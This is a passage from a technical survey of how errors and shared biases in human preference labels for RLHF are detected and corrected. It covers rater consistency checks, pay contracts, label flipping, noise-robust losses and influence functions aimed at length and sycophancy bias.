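Raters who guess occasionally are much harder to spot than raters who guess all the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the occasional guessers. In its model, a rater treats a share $\eta$ of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. When careful, the rater picks each response with the same probability as the population as a whole, so even a rater who is always careful will sometimes disagree with an expert.

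Liu and colleagues' main result on expert checks is a lower limit on the error of any test. They calculated it for four preference datasets, using preference models to estimate how people would split on each pair. For three of the datasets, an expert would need to inspect about 100 to 500 labels per rater to bring the error down to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly assessment may require experts to inspect a few hundred labels per rater. They point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts label the data instead.

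They propose using repeated items. If a careful rater gives a different answer on a share $d$ of repeats, the probability that two labels match is

$$\eta(1-d) + \frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

This doesn't depend on what an expert or anyone else prefers. The calculations mostly assume that careful raters change their minds on 1% of repeats. The next table uses the model to compare a rater who is always careful with one who guesses on a fifth of items. In this comparison, the expert always picks the response that most people prefer. The last column shows roughly how many checked labels are needed to keep the chance of misjudging either rater to 5%.

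| Check | Match rate, always careful | Match rate, guesses on a fifth | Labels to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, people split 70 to 30 | 70% | 66% | 1,500 |
| Expert, people split 95 to 5 | 95% | 86% | 110 |
| Repeats, careful raters change 1% of answers | 99% | 89% | 60 |
| Repeats, careful raters change 20% of answers | 80% | 74% | 530 |

Repeated questions work very well if careful raters nearly always give the same answer. But careful raters may well change their minds on close calls, where expert checks are also weakest. Much of the advantage of repeated questions therefore depends on how often careful raters give the same answer, which Liu and colleagues assume and don't measure.

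### Paying raters for consistency

Liu and colleagues also suggest basing pay on these checks. The company can't see how carefully someone works, and careful work takes effort, so a rater on fixed pay has little financial reason to be careful. Under a bonus contract, the rater receives a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if enough repeated labels match. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share that match.

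The researchers compare both contracts with an ideal in which the company directly sees how careful the rater is. Real contracts fall short of this ideal because a careful rater can still lose money through bad luck, and people who dislike risk want higher average pay to compensate. With $n$ repeats, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for the bonus and $1/n$ for linear pay. Going from 100 repeats to 400 would cut it to roughly 44% of its former size with the bonus and to 25% with linear pay. The researchers prove that no contract can improve on the $1/n$ rate.

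Earlier work found that bonuses are best when raters choose between a few fixed levels of effort. Linear pay does better here because raters can adjust their effort by any amount. Liu and colleagues derived these results from proofs and numerical calculations and did not test the contracts on real raters.

A real trial could turn out very differently, because in the model, raters who want to save effort guess at random. A rater paid for consistency would do better to follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response, which takes a few seconds per item and earns full pay under either contract. The scheme could then pay raters for the kind of systematic bias that RLHF amplifies. Adding gold items in which the shorter response is better would make that rule less profitable.

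### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses by how much they liked them. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language-embedding model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within a rater.

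| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

These figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, and a rater can reasonably give different responses different scores. A robustness check in the same paper also gives a very different rate for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, without explaining the difference. The median of 56.4% is more consistent with that rate than with the 19.9%.

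The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of these pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, about 29% of the differences between a rater's two scores were larger than 15 points, and 17% were larger than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in different words.

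The clearest evidence of inconsistent rating is 44 cases from PRISM in which one rater gave identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types, each with its own remedy.

| Type of response | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 by one person | Exclude or give less weight |
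| Constructed preference: the rater forms an opinion on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the task or the text | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 91 and 50 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference that is not yet settled | 1 | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good, scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

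Only some of these problems call for removing a rater. Eighteen of the 44 cases involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk, which a developer could stop asking people to score. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest letting raters say they are unsure.

The counts are weak evidence of how common each type is, because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency and judged the types partly by content. They classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a reason to prefer one score to another, so the link between small talk and non-attitudes is partly a result of the method. People may also use a 100-point scale erratically and still choose reliably between two responses.

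### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

To study the effect of filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_a^{\text{rand}}(t)\big]}.$$

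The ratio divides the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the average variance of random sets of the same number of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across the whole dataset.

Raters with below-median inconsistency scored harm 13.19 points higher on average than those above the median. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If inconsistency were only random error, the two groups should have had similar averages. Removing the less consistent half therefore raises the average harm score as well as reducing noise.

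The researchers then simulated a small project in which five raters judge each prompt and the majority decides whether it is harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that using only the more consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An appendix instead gives counts of 17 reversed prompts with only the more consistent raters and 11 with only the less consistent ones, and there is no explanation there of how these counts relate to the percentage. The filter was also drastic, since it discarded half the raters.

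The measure can't establish that the stricter verdicts are right, because prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. A rater who scores five self-harm prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to their severity has a high variance, while one who gives all five a 90 has a variance of zero. The second rater counts as more consistent, though the first may be paying closer attention. This could also explain part of the correlation, because someone who regards everything on a sensitive theme as very harmful will have both a high average and a low variance.

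Even a better measure of consistency would not show whether a rater's labels are correct. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always applies the same unusual reading of "helpful" or "harmful" can pass all of the paper's consistency checks. They suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing whether different groups respond differently to the same items.

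They also found no easy way to predict who would be inconsistent. In a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms raters, demographic background, politics, religion, social media use and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, and the result for PRISM was similar. Small effects remain possible, but a developer can't screen out inconsistent raters by their profile. Inconsistency also varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad raters, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

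Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they call the effect of filtering on reward models an open question. Their results show that removing raters can change the verdicts considerably, but it is unknown whether it improves them.

### Strain that many raters share

All these checks assume that at least some raters, or the same rater at another time, will judge differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a possible bias that would often violate this assumption. They suggest that raters who work under stress for long periods, perhaps reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Raters often work for the same few suppliers, with similar schedules and material, so many could shift in the same direction.

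If a share $f$ of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of choosing a supportive response by $s$, the overall probability rises by $fs$. In one of the paper's examples, strained raters provide 20% of labels and strain raises their probability by 15 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this split to a reward gap of 0.12. Training to the optimum with a penalty strength of 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the supportive response by about 3.3.

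Because these raters share working conditions, their labels also give less information than the number of raters suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation for RLHF raters.

Agreement checks would miss a shift that affects every rater, and could even penalise a rater who was coping well. Repeating an item within the same week would also miss it if the rater was under strain both times. Gold items that stay the same for months, or items repeated before and after a period of distressing work, would be more likely to detect it. Stiennon and colleagues included the same kind of comparison in most batches, which could reveal such a change if some of the comparisons involved emotional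 support.

This is still a hypothesis, and its effect has not been measured. Public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little about people who compare chatbot responses. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that raters will favour unconditional support more as they see more distressing content. Only developers and their suppliers hold the records needed to test this.

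Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose auditing the models first. Their audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It measures features such as how early a response offers validation and the ratio of validating sentences to sentences that offer practical help. They plan a pilot on three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, from successive training stages. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for this model, so the pilot can only test whether the measurements work. To show that strain changes human labels, researchers would need records from working raters or an ethically reviewed, controlled experiment that compares ratings under neutral and stressful conditions.

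## Using reward models to remove or correct doubtful labels

Screening raters takes extra work, such as preparing gold items, repeating pairs or collecting several opinions on the same response. A developer who already has a preference dataset can instead train a reward model on it and look for labels that contradict the model's scores after training. This requires only computing time, and it can catch a good rater's occasional mistake without removing the rater. But the scores reflect what most of the labels have in common, so the method is much better at finding random errors than shared biases.

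### Labels that a reward model struggles to fit

A reward model first learns patterns that help it predict many labels. If most raters prefer a response that answers the question to one that dodges it, the model soon scores the first kind higher. When a rater clicks the wrong button, the label contradicts those scores, and the model can fit it only by memorising that pair. Wrong labels therefore tend to have a high loss until the model has trained long enough to memorise them.

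Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tracked the loss on each pair over repeated passes through Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. Most pairs had a low and steady loss. Some kept a high loss throughout, which suggested a wrong label or a difficult pair. On others the loss fluctuated, and many of these contained two responses that people also found hard to tell apart. A reward model trained only on low-loss pairs, in a set half the size of the full dataset, produced a better policy than one trained on all the pairs.

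A high loss can also mean that the pair is unusual, or that the rater noticed something most raters missed. More labels would help separate these cases, but they are expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that it can take 97 labels on a single pair to estimate how often people prefer one of the responses, within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence.

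### Score gaps averaged over ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, turned this idea into an algorithm, which they tested further in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024). They train ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders. For each pair, they subtract the score of the rejected response from the score of the chosen one and average the result over the models:

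$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x_i,y_w) - r_m(x_i,y_l)\big).$$

A negative average means that the models, on average, scored the response the rater rejected higher than the one the rater chose. The average was negative for about 25% of the hh-rlhf training data, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. The table shows three of the researchers' examples, with the probability of the rater's choice calculated from each gap using the Bradley-Terry formula.

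| Request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Average gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of sensible advice | −5.86 | 0.3% |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | A question about the kind of running | A question about the kind of programme | 0.0027 | 50.1% |
| A singer's home address | A refusal | An address | 9.16 | 99.99% |

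The label in the first row is almost certainly a mistake. In the second row it hardly matters which response won, and the label in the third is clearly right.

To check the method on more than a few examples, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label held-out pairs from the same dataset. They sorted the pairs by average gap into groups of 500. The original labels matched GPT-4's for 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest gaps. Flipping the labels in the lowest group would make about 84% of them match. Flipping those near zero would slightly reduce the share that match, so a negative gap alone doesn't justify flipping a label.

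The researchers also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on held-out labels, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. After the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths, that data was about as useful as normal data.

This second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had selected the lowest fifth for having labels that contradicted the general pattern in the dataset. A model trained on those labels would learn the opposite pattern, and flipping them would restore the original one, whether or not it was correct. The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence that the labels were wrong, though GPT-4 may share some of the raters' biases.

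### Deleting and flipping

Deleting doubtful labels is the simplest treatment, but researchers disagree about which ones to delete. Lin and colleagues ignore the sign of the gap and delete the pairs whose two scores are closest. They reason that a win-or-lose label exaggerates a slight preference, so pairs with a clear winner distort training less. This rule would remove the running example and keep the studying example, even though the studying example's label is much more likely to be wrong. In a check of 512 pairs, the original labels matched GPT-4's for 83% of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps in either direction. That agreement is high, but some of the remaining 17% are presumably mislabeled pairs that the filter keeps.

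Zhang and colleagues exclude labels temporarily during training. They train two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which it gives the rater's choice the highest probability, and the other model trains on them. If the developer expects 20% of labels to be wrong, each model selects 80% of the batch. The pairs also become harder as training goes on. A reward model that selected its own training data could keep reinforcing its early mistakes, and this approach did worse in the researchers' tests.

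Flipping keeps the pair and reverses the label. This recovers useful information if the label was wrong, but if the label was correct, flipping replaces it with an incorrect one, whereas deletion only loses it. Wang and colleagues therefore advise flipping only where the developer can identify wrong labels accurately. In their main tests, they flipped the 10% of labels with the lowest gaps, although 25% had negative gaps.

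### Down-weighting

A developer who is unsure about a label can reduce its influence instead. If $p$ is the reward model's probability for the rater's choice, label smoothing uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha\log(1-p).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary loss, and $\alpha = 1$ flips the label. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss is lowest at $p = 80\%$, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39 between the scores, so widening the gap further would raise the loss.

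Wang and colleagues also tried choosing the amount of smoothing separately for each pair. Their target for $p$ is $\sigma(\hat\mu)$, the probability in the last column of the table above. The target of 0.3% practically flips the label in the studying example. The target of 50.1% pushes the scores in the running example together. The label on the request for an address stays almost unchanged.

Under this rule, swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of the gap but leaves the loss unchanged, so the rater's label affects the new reward model only through its effect on the ten earlier ones. The new model learns to reproduce their average judgement, including any bias in it.

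A further variant, the adaptive margin, asks for a wider gap between scores on pairs where the ten models already found a clear difference. (The printed formula subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so the experiments presumably used a different form.)

The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4-turbo compare each with an ordinary RLHF policy on 100 prompts per measure. Each cell gives the new policy's wins, ties and losses.

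| Treatment | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping the lowest gaps | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 |
| Adaptive margin | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 65 / 10 / 25 |
| Smoothing by average gap | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 |

Flipping and smoothing helped a lot with harmlessness and little, if at all, with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels on harmful prompts were noisier. For summaries, the small advantage from flipping could easily be due to chance.

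These results come from real labels with no artificial errors, which makes them more relevant than most in this area. But the cleaned reward models also led to longer responses. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended questions, responses averaged 338 tokens after ordinary RLHF, 364 after flipping and 386 after smoothing. The researchers did not test whether the extra text was useful or whether the cleaning had strengthened a length bias.

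### A loss that expects mistakes

Another approach leaves the labels alone and builds an error rate into the loss. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that each label has a probability $\eta$ of being reversed. If $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability that an error-free rater would prefer the chosen response, where $\Delta$ is its lead in score, the probability of seeing the actual label is

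$$(1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p).$$

Taking the negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives their loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

This is the ordinary loss when $\eta = 0$. With a positive $\eta$, a surprising label can be treated as a mistake instead of changing the reward model's scores. The table compares how strongly one label affects the score gap under each loss.

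| Current lead of the chosen response | Pull under the ordinary loss | Pull with an assumed error rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| −5.86 | 0.997 | 0.008 |

Under the corrected loss, a label that badly contradicts the scores has almost no influence, so the studying example would practically drop out of training without anyone deleting it.

The developer has to choose $\eta$ without knowing the true error rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that an estimate above the true rate still leads to the right answer. Their proof assumes that every pair has one correct winner, which an error-free rater would always choose, and that the chance of a mistake is below one half on every pair.

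### Tests with artificial errors

Nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so researchers often flip some at random and measure how well a method performs with these added errors. Researchers have tested both the paired reward models and the corrected loss with and without such flips. Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary training first, then the result for the new method.

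| Test | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired models, accuracy on hh-rlhf labels | 68.1 / 72.4 | 66.5 / 70.4 | 60.0 / 61.1 |
| Paired models, accuracy on RewardBench | 66.5 / 77.6 | 65.8 / 76.2 | 64.4 / 74.4 |
| Corrected loss, win rate in dialogue | 80.0 / 81.4 | 78.3 / 78.9 | 69.7 / 72.6 |
| Corrected loss, win rate in summaries | 79.4 / 82.8 | 76.4 / 83.2 | 69.1 / 77.5 |

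Zhang and colleagues trained the paired models in both rows on hh-rlhf and used RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, to see whether the gains held on other data. To test the corrected loss, Wang, Liu and colleagues generated 20 responses to each prompt with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-5 then compared that response with the model's default response.

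The corrected loss improved win rates by only 1.4 and 3.4 percentage points on the original labels, and by 2.9 and 8.4 points after the researchers flipped 40% of them. Because the original labels also contain errors, this is severe corruption. If a quarter were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would leave 45% wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The abstract of *Two Minds Better Than One* reports a gain of 9.94 points on RewardBench with 40% of labels flipped. The gain was larger without added flips, at 11.1 points. If the method worked mainly by removing wrong labels, we would expect it to help more when more labels were wrong. Part of the benefit may come from presenting easy pairs first.

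If a method works well on labels that were flipped at random, it can handle random errors such as careless clicks, but this test doesn't measure whether it can handle biases that raters share.

### Estimates of how many labels are wrong

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report how much of five public datasets looks mislabelled.

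| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged as doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| hh-rlhf | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. Nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong, so the figures are not measured error rates.

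The hh-rlhf figure is probably too high. According to Lin and colleagues, the dataset has about 160,000 training pairs, half the number of samples in the table. Pan and colleagues work with labels on single responses, so they seem to have split each pair into a good response and a bad one. But preference labels are only relative, so when both responses are good, the one the rater ranked lower is still labelled "bad". It then looks mislabelled, though the rater made no mistake. The ten reward models' comparisons within each pair contradicted about 25% of the labels in the same dataset.

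A low figure can mislead too. If every rater in a project always chose the longer response, a model could predict the labels almost perfectly, and Cleanlab would flag very few. The 3.58% for HelpSteer therefore means its labels are fairly predictable, but they could still be biased.

The method that Pan and colleagues propose, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a mathematical way of finding the cheapest match between two collections. It matches labelled responses with the reward model's predictions. A match is cheap when the responses are similar in meaning and the label fits the predicted score:

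$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j).$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are numerical representations of the two responses, $r_i$ is the label on one, $\hat r_j$ is the prediction for the other, and $\ell$ measures the difference between the label and the prediction. Matching every label would mean fitting the wrong ones too, so SelectiveRM matches only a set share and leaves out those that match worst. With an estimated error rate of 20%, it would use 80% of the data. A response labelled "good" whose close neighbours all have low predicted scores would probably be left out.

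For their main tests, Pan and colleagues used the three datasets with few flagged labels, treated the original labels as correct and flipped some of them. With 20% flipped, SelectiveRM had a mean squared error of 0.063 on HelpSteer and 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, against 0.083 and 0.089 for ordinary training. The best of the older methods they tried came close, at 0.066 and 0.062. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors imitate a systematic pattern in correct data. They call this an adversarial scenario, but an ordinary length bias would have the same effect.

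### When most raters share the bias

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels. On 8,000 ordinary pairs, raters choose the better response 90% of the time and their mistakes are random. On the other 2,000, the longer answer is worse, but raters choose it 80% of the time.

A reward model that learns both patterns accurately scores the better response 2.2 higher on the ordinary pairs and the long, worse answer 1.39 higher on the others. Its scores therefore contradict 1,200 labels: 800 random errors on ordinary pairs and 400 correct labels from raters who chose the short answer.

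| Treatment | Labels left | Wrong labels overall | Wrong labels where the long answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 24% | 80% |
| Delete all contradicted labels | 8,800 | 18% | 100% |
| Flip all contradicted labels | 10,000 | 20% | 100% |
| Flip the lowest 8% | 10,000 | 16% | 80% |

All three treatments make the dataset more accurate overall, but deleting or flipping every contradicted label also removes all the evidence that a short answer can beat a long one. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss this loss. The reward model's preference for the long answer can then grow as far as training allows.

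The cautious cut-off in the last row works better because the random errors have the lowest gaps, at −2.2, while the correct minority labels are at −1.39, but it leaves the bias unchanged. If the bias were stronger and raters chose the long answer 95% of the time, the 100 correct labels would have gaps of −2.94 and would be removed first.

If raters instead chose the long answer on 40% of these pairs, the reward model would learn to favour the short one, and the filter would remove real mistakes. Such a filter pushes the labels for each type of pair towards whatever most raters chose, which helps if most of them were right.

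Using more reward models doesn't correct the raters' length bias, because ten models trained on the same labels will all learn it. The two models that select data for each other have the same limitation.

The corrected loss also makes a shared bias worse. With an assumed error rate of 10%, it treats an 80% preference for the long answer as an 87.5% preference lowered by rating mistakes, so the reward gap grows from 1.39 to 1.95. It also amplifies sycophancy. If raters prefer agreement with a false claim 56% of the time, an assumed error rate of 20% raises this to 60%. In the earlier example of a policy that starts by agreeing 30% of the time, strong optimisation ($\beta = 10$) would then raise the rate of agreement to 96% instead of 83%.

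This doesn't contradict the proof by Wang, Liu and colleagues, because most raters are wrong on these pairs and the proof excludes that case. But a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether most raters are wrong.

The studying example shows why this is hard to spot. The rater chose a short response over a long one, and the models rightly contradicted the choice. In the shopkeeper example, a rater who did the sum and chose the curt, correct answer over the long, flattering one could produce a label that looks the same. An AI judge may not be able to tell the two labels apart either, since *PARIKSHA* found that AI judges also tend to choose longer answers.

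### What trusted labels add

A small set of labels from careful experts can reveal a bias that can't be seen in the rest of the dataset. If experts relabelled a random 5% of the 10,000 pairs, they would see about 100 on which the long answer was worse, and would overturn the original label on about 80 of them. Their estimate of the error rate on such pairs would usually be within 8 percentage points of the truth, which is easily accurate enough to expose the bias. But a bias that affected only 20 pairs in the dataset would probably appear at most once in their sample.

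Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use trusted labels to estimate how error rates vary from response to response. Their method works with single responses marked good or bad. For each response $x$, a small neural network estimates $\mu(x)$, the chance that raters mark a good response as bad, and $\nu(x)$, the chance that they mark a bad one as good. Then

$$P(\text{marked good}) = \big(1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)\big)\,P(\text{good}) + \nu(x).$$

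Suppose raters mark 25% of a certain kind of short answer as good. Most of the answers may be bad, or the raters may be unfair to them, and the raters' labels alone can't show which. If trusted labels suggest that raters mark 60% of good answers as bad ($\mu = 0.6$) and 5% of bad answers as good ($\nu = 0.05$), the true share of good answers is (0.25 − 0.05)/0.35, or about 57%. CleanRM trains the network by optimal transport so that the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar responses, then uses the estimated rates to correct the reward model's loss.

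The correction works only if $\mu + \nu$ is less than 1, meaning a good response must be more likely to be marked good than a bad response is. In the example, raters mislabel most of the good short answers, but their labels still contain enough information to correct. The method can therefore handle some majority errors that the loss in *Unbiased Alignment* can't.

The researchers kept 5% of the original labels as trusted and flipped some of the rest. The chance of a flip varied between responses according to a model's predictions. The next table gives $R^2$ on the test labels, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing only as well as always predicting the average.

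| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM, no trusted labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method with trusted labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Assuming that every label is equally likely to be wrong can make results much worse. When the researchers replaced the individual error rates with a single rate for all responses, the HelpSteer result fell from 0.343 to 0.100.

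The "clean" labels in this experiment are the datasets' original labels, which for UltraFeedback came from an AI model. CleanRM was good at recovering these labels after they were artificially corrupted, but any bias in the originals was also in the trusted set and the test set. To correct a real bias that labelers share, the method needs trusted labels from people who don't have that bias.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put more effort into their trusted labels. They started with 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, human raters labelled a gold set under a strict protocol, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code. Language models labelled a larger set, guided by similar examples that people had already labelled.

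The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the gold set. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs for new labels, and they retrieved fewer for each pair it got right. They repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. This process can uncover a bias that the reward model shares with most of the public labels, provided the gold set includes cases where that bias leads to the wrong choice.

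The second stage processed the remaining millions of pairs automatically. The researchers kept a pair without rechecking it if the best reward model from the first stage strongly agreed with its existing label. A bias that remained after the first stage could therefore also remain after the second.

The researchers used this data to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on the language model Qwen3. It averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. The project changed both the amount and the quality of the data, so this gap can't be attributed to cleaning alone. However, Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that in separate tests, both the human labels and the human guidance for the AI labels improved the results.

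## Detecting labels affected by one known bias

General noise filters tend to preserve any bias that most raters share. A developer who suspects a particular bias can instead use a small set of pairs in which that bias leads to the wrong choice. Min and colleagues estimate how each training label affects a reward model's performance on such a set and flag the labels that lower that performance.

### Estimating the effect of one label

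Min and colleagues built their validation sets from held-out hh-rlhf pairs. For length bias, they kept the 2,629 pairs in which the rater chose the shorter response. For sycophancy, they kept 171 pairs in which the rater chose the response that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored as less sycophantic. A reward model that favours long or flattering responses will have a high loss on these pairs.

The obvious way to measure a label's effect is to remove it, retrain the reward model and see how the validation loss changes. With 15,000 labels, that would take 15,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model:

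$$\mathcal{I}(d_i) = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(d_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell(d_i)$ is the loss on label $i$, and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the total loss on the validation set. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The formula has a minus sign because training on a label moves the parameters the opposite way. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the training loss curves, and its inverse reduces this movement in directions where it would quickly raise the loss on the other labels. The result is the rate at which the validation loss changes as label $i$ gets more weight. If it is positive, the label makes the model worse on the validation set.

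Suppose a reward model has one parameter, $w$, the amount it adds to the score for every extra 100 words, and $w$ is 0.5. Training on a label that favours the longer response increases $w$. On a validation pair whose winner is 100 words shorter, raising $w$ to 0.6 increases the loss from 0.97 to 1.04, so the label has a positive influence. In this model, every label that favours a longer response has a positive influence on that pair's loss, even if the longer response was better. A real reward model can represent much more than length, so it has some chance of distinguishing padding from information.

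Min and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by compressing each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 labels takes about 11 hours, and computing the influences then takes 92 seconds. A developer who keeps the compressed gradients can test for another bias by swapping in a new validation set.

### A test with planted bias

Min and colleagues added a length bias to 15,000 hh-rlhf pairs by labeling the longer response as preferred in a random fifth of them. This flipped only 6.56% of all the labels because the longer response was already preferred in most of those pairs. They added a sycophancy bias to another 15,000 pairs by flipping 4.17% of the labels, choosing pairs where the rejected response was slightly more sycophantic than the preferred one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset and ranked the labels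 by influence.

The detection score in the table is the chance that a flipped label ranks as more suspect than an untouched one, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The last two rows are calculated from the false-alarm rates in the paper.

| | Length bias | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 984 | about 626 |
| Detection score, influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
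| Detection score, reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Labels to flag to catch 80% of the flips | about 5,500 | about 7,800 |
| Share of those labels that were flipped | 14% | 6% |

The influence function also did better than GPT-4o. At the same rate of false alarms, it caught 5.3 percentage points more of the length flips and 14.8 points more of the sycophancy flips. But flipped labels are rare, so even a fairly good ranking produces long lists of mostly untouched labels. To catch four-fifths of the sycophancy flips, a developer would have to flag more than half the dataset. (Some of the untouched labels were probably wrong to begin with, so not all of these are false alarms.)

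About 50 validation examples were enough to reach most of this performance, which makes the method practical where expert labels are expensive. The examples need to resemble the training data, however. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, whose prompts are more varied and whose responses come from a newer model, the score for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.620. That is slightly below the score of about 0.64 that would result from flagging every label that favours the longer response.

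The choice of winners in the validation set matters even more. When the longer response always won, the score was 0.202, about as far below 0.5 as 0.800 is above it. This suggests that the ranking mainly reflects which length wins in the validation set, and much less which response is better. A set with both kinds of pairs scored lower than one with only short winners, but it still detected the bias. A mixed set may be worth the lower score because it doesn't treat every long winner as suspect.

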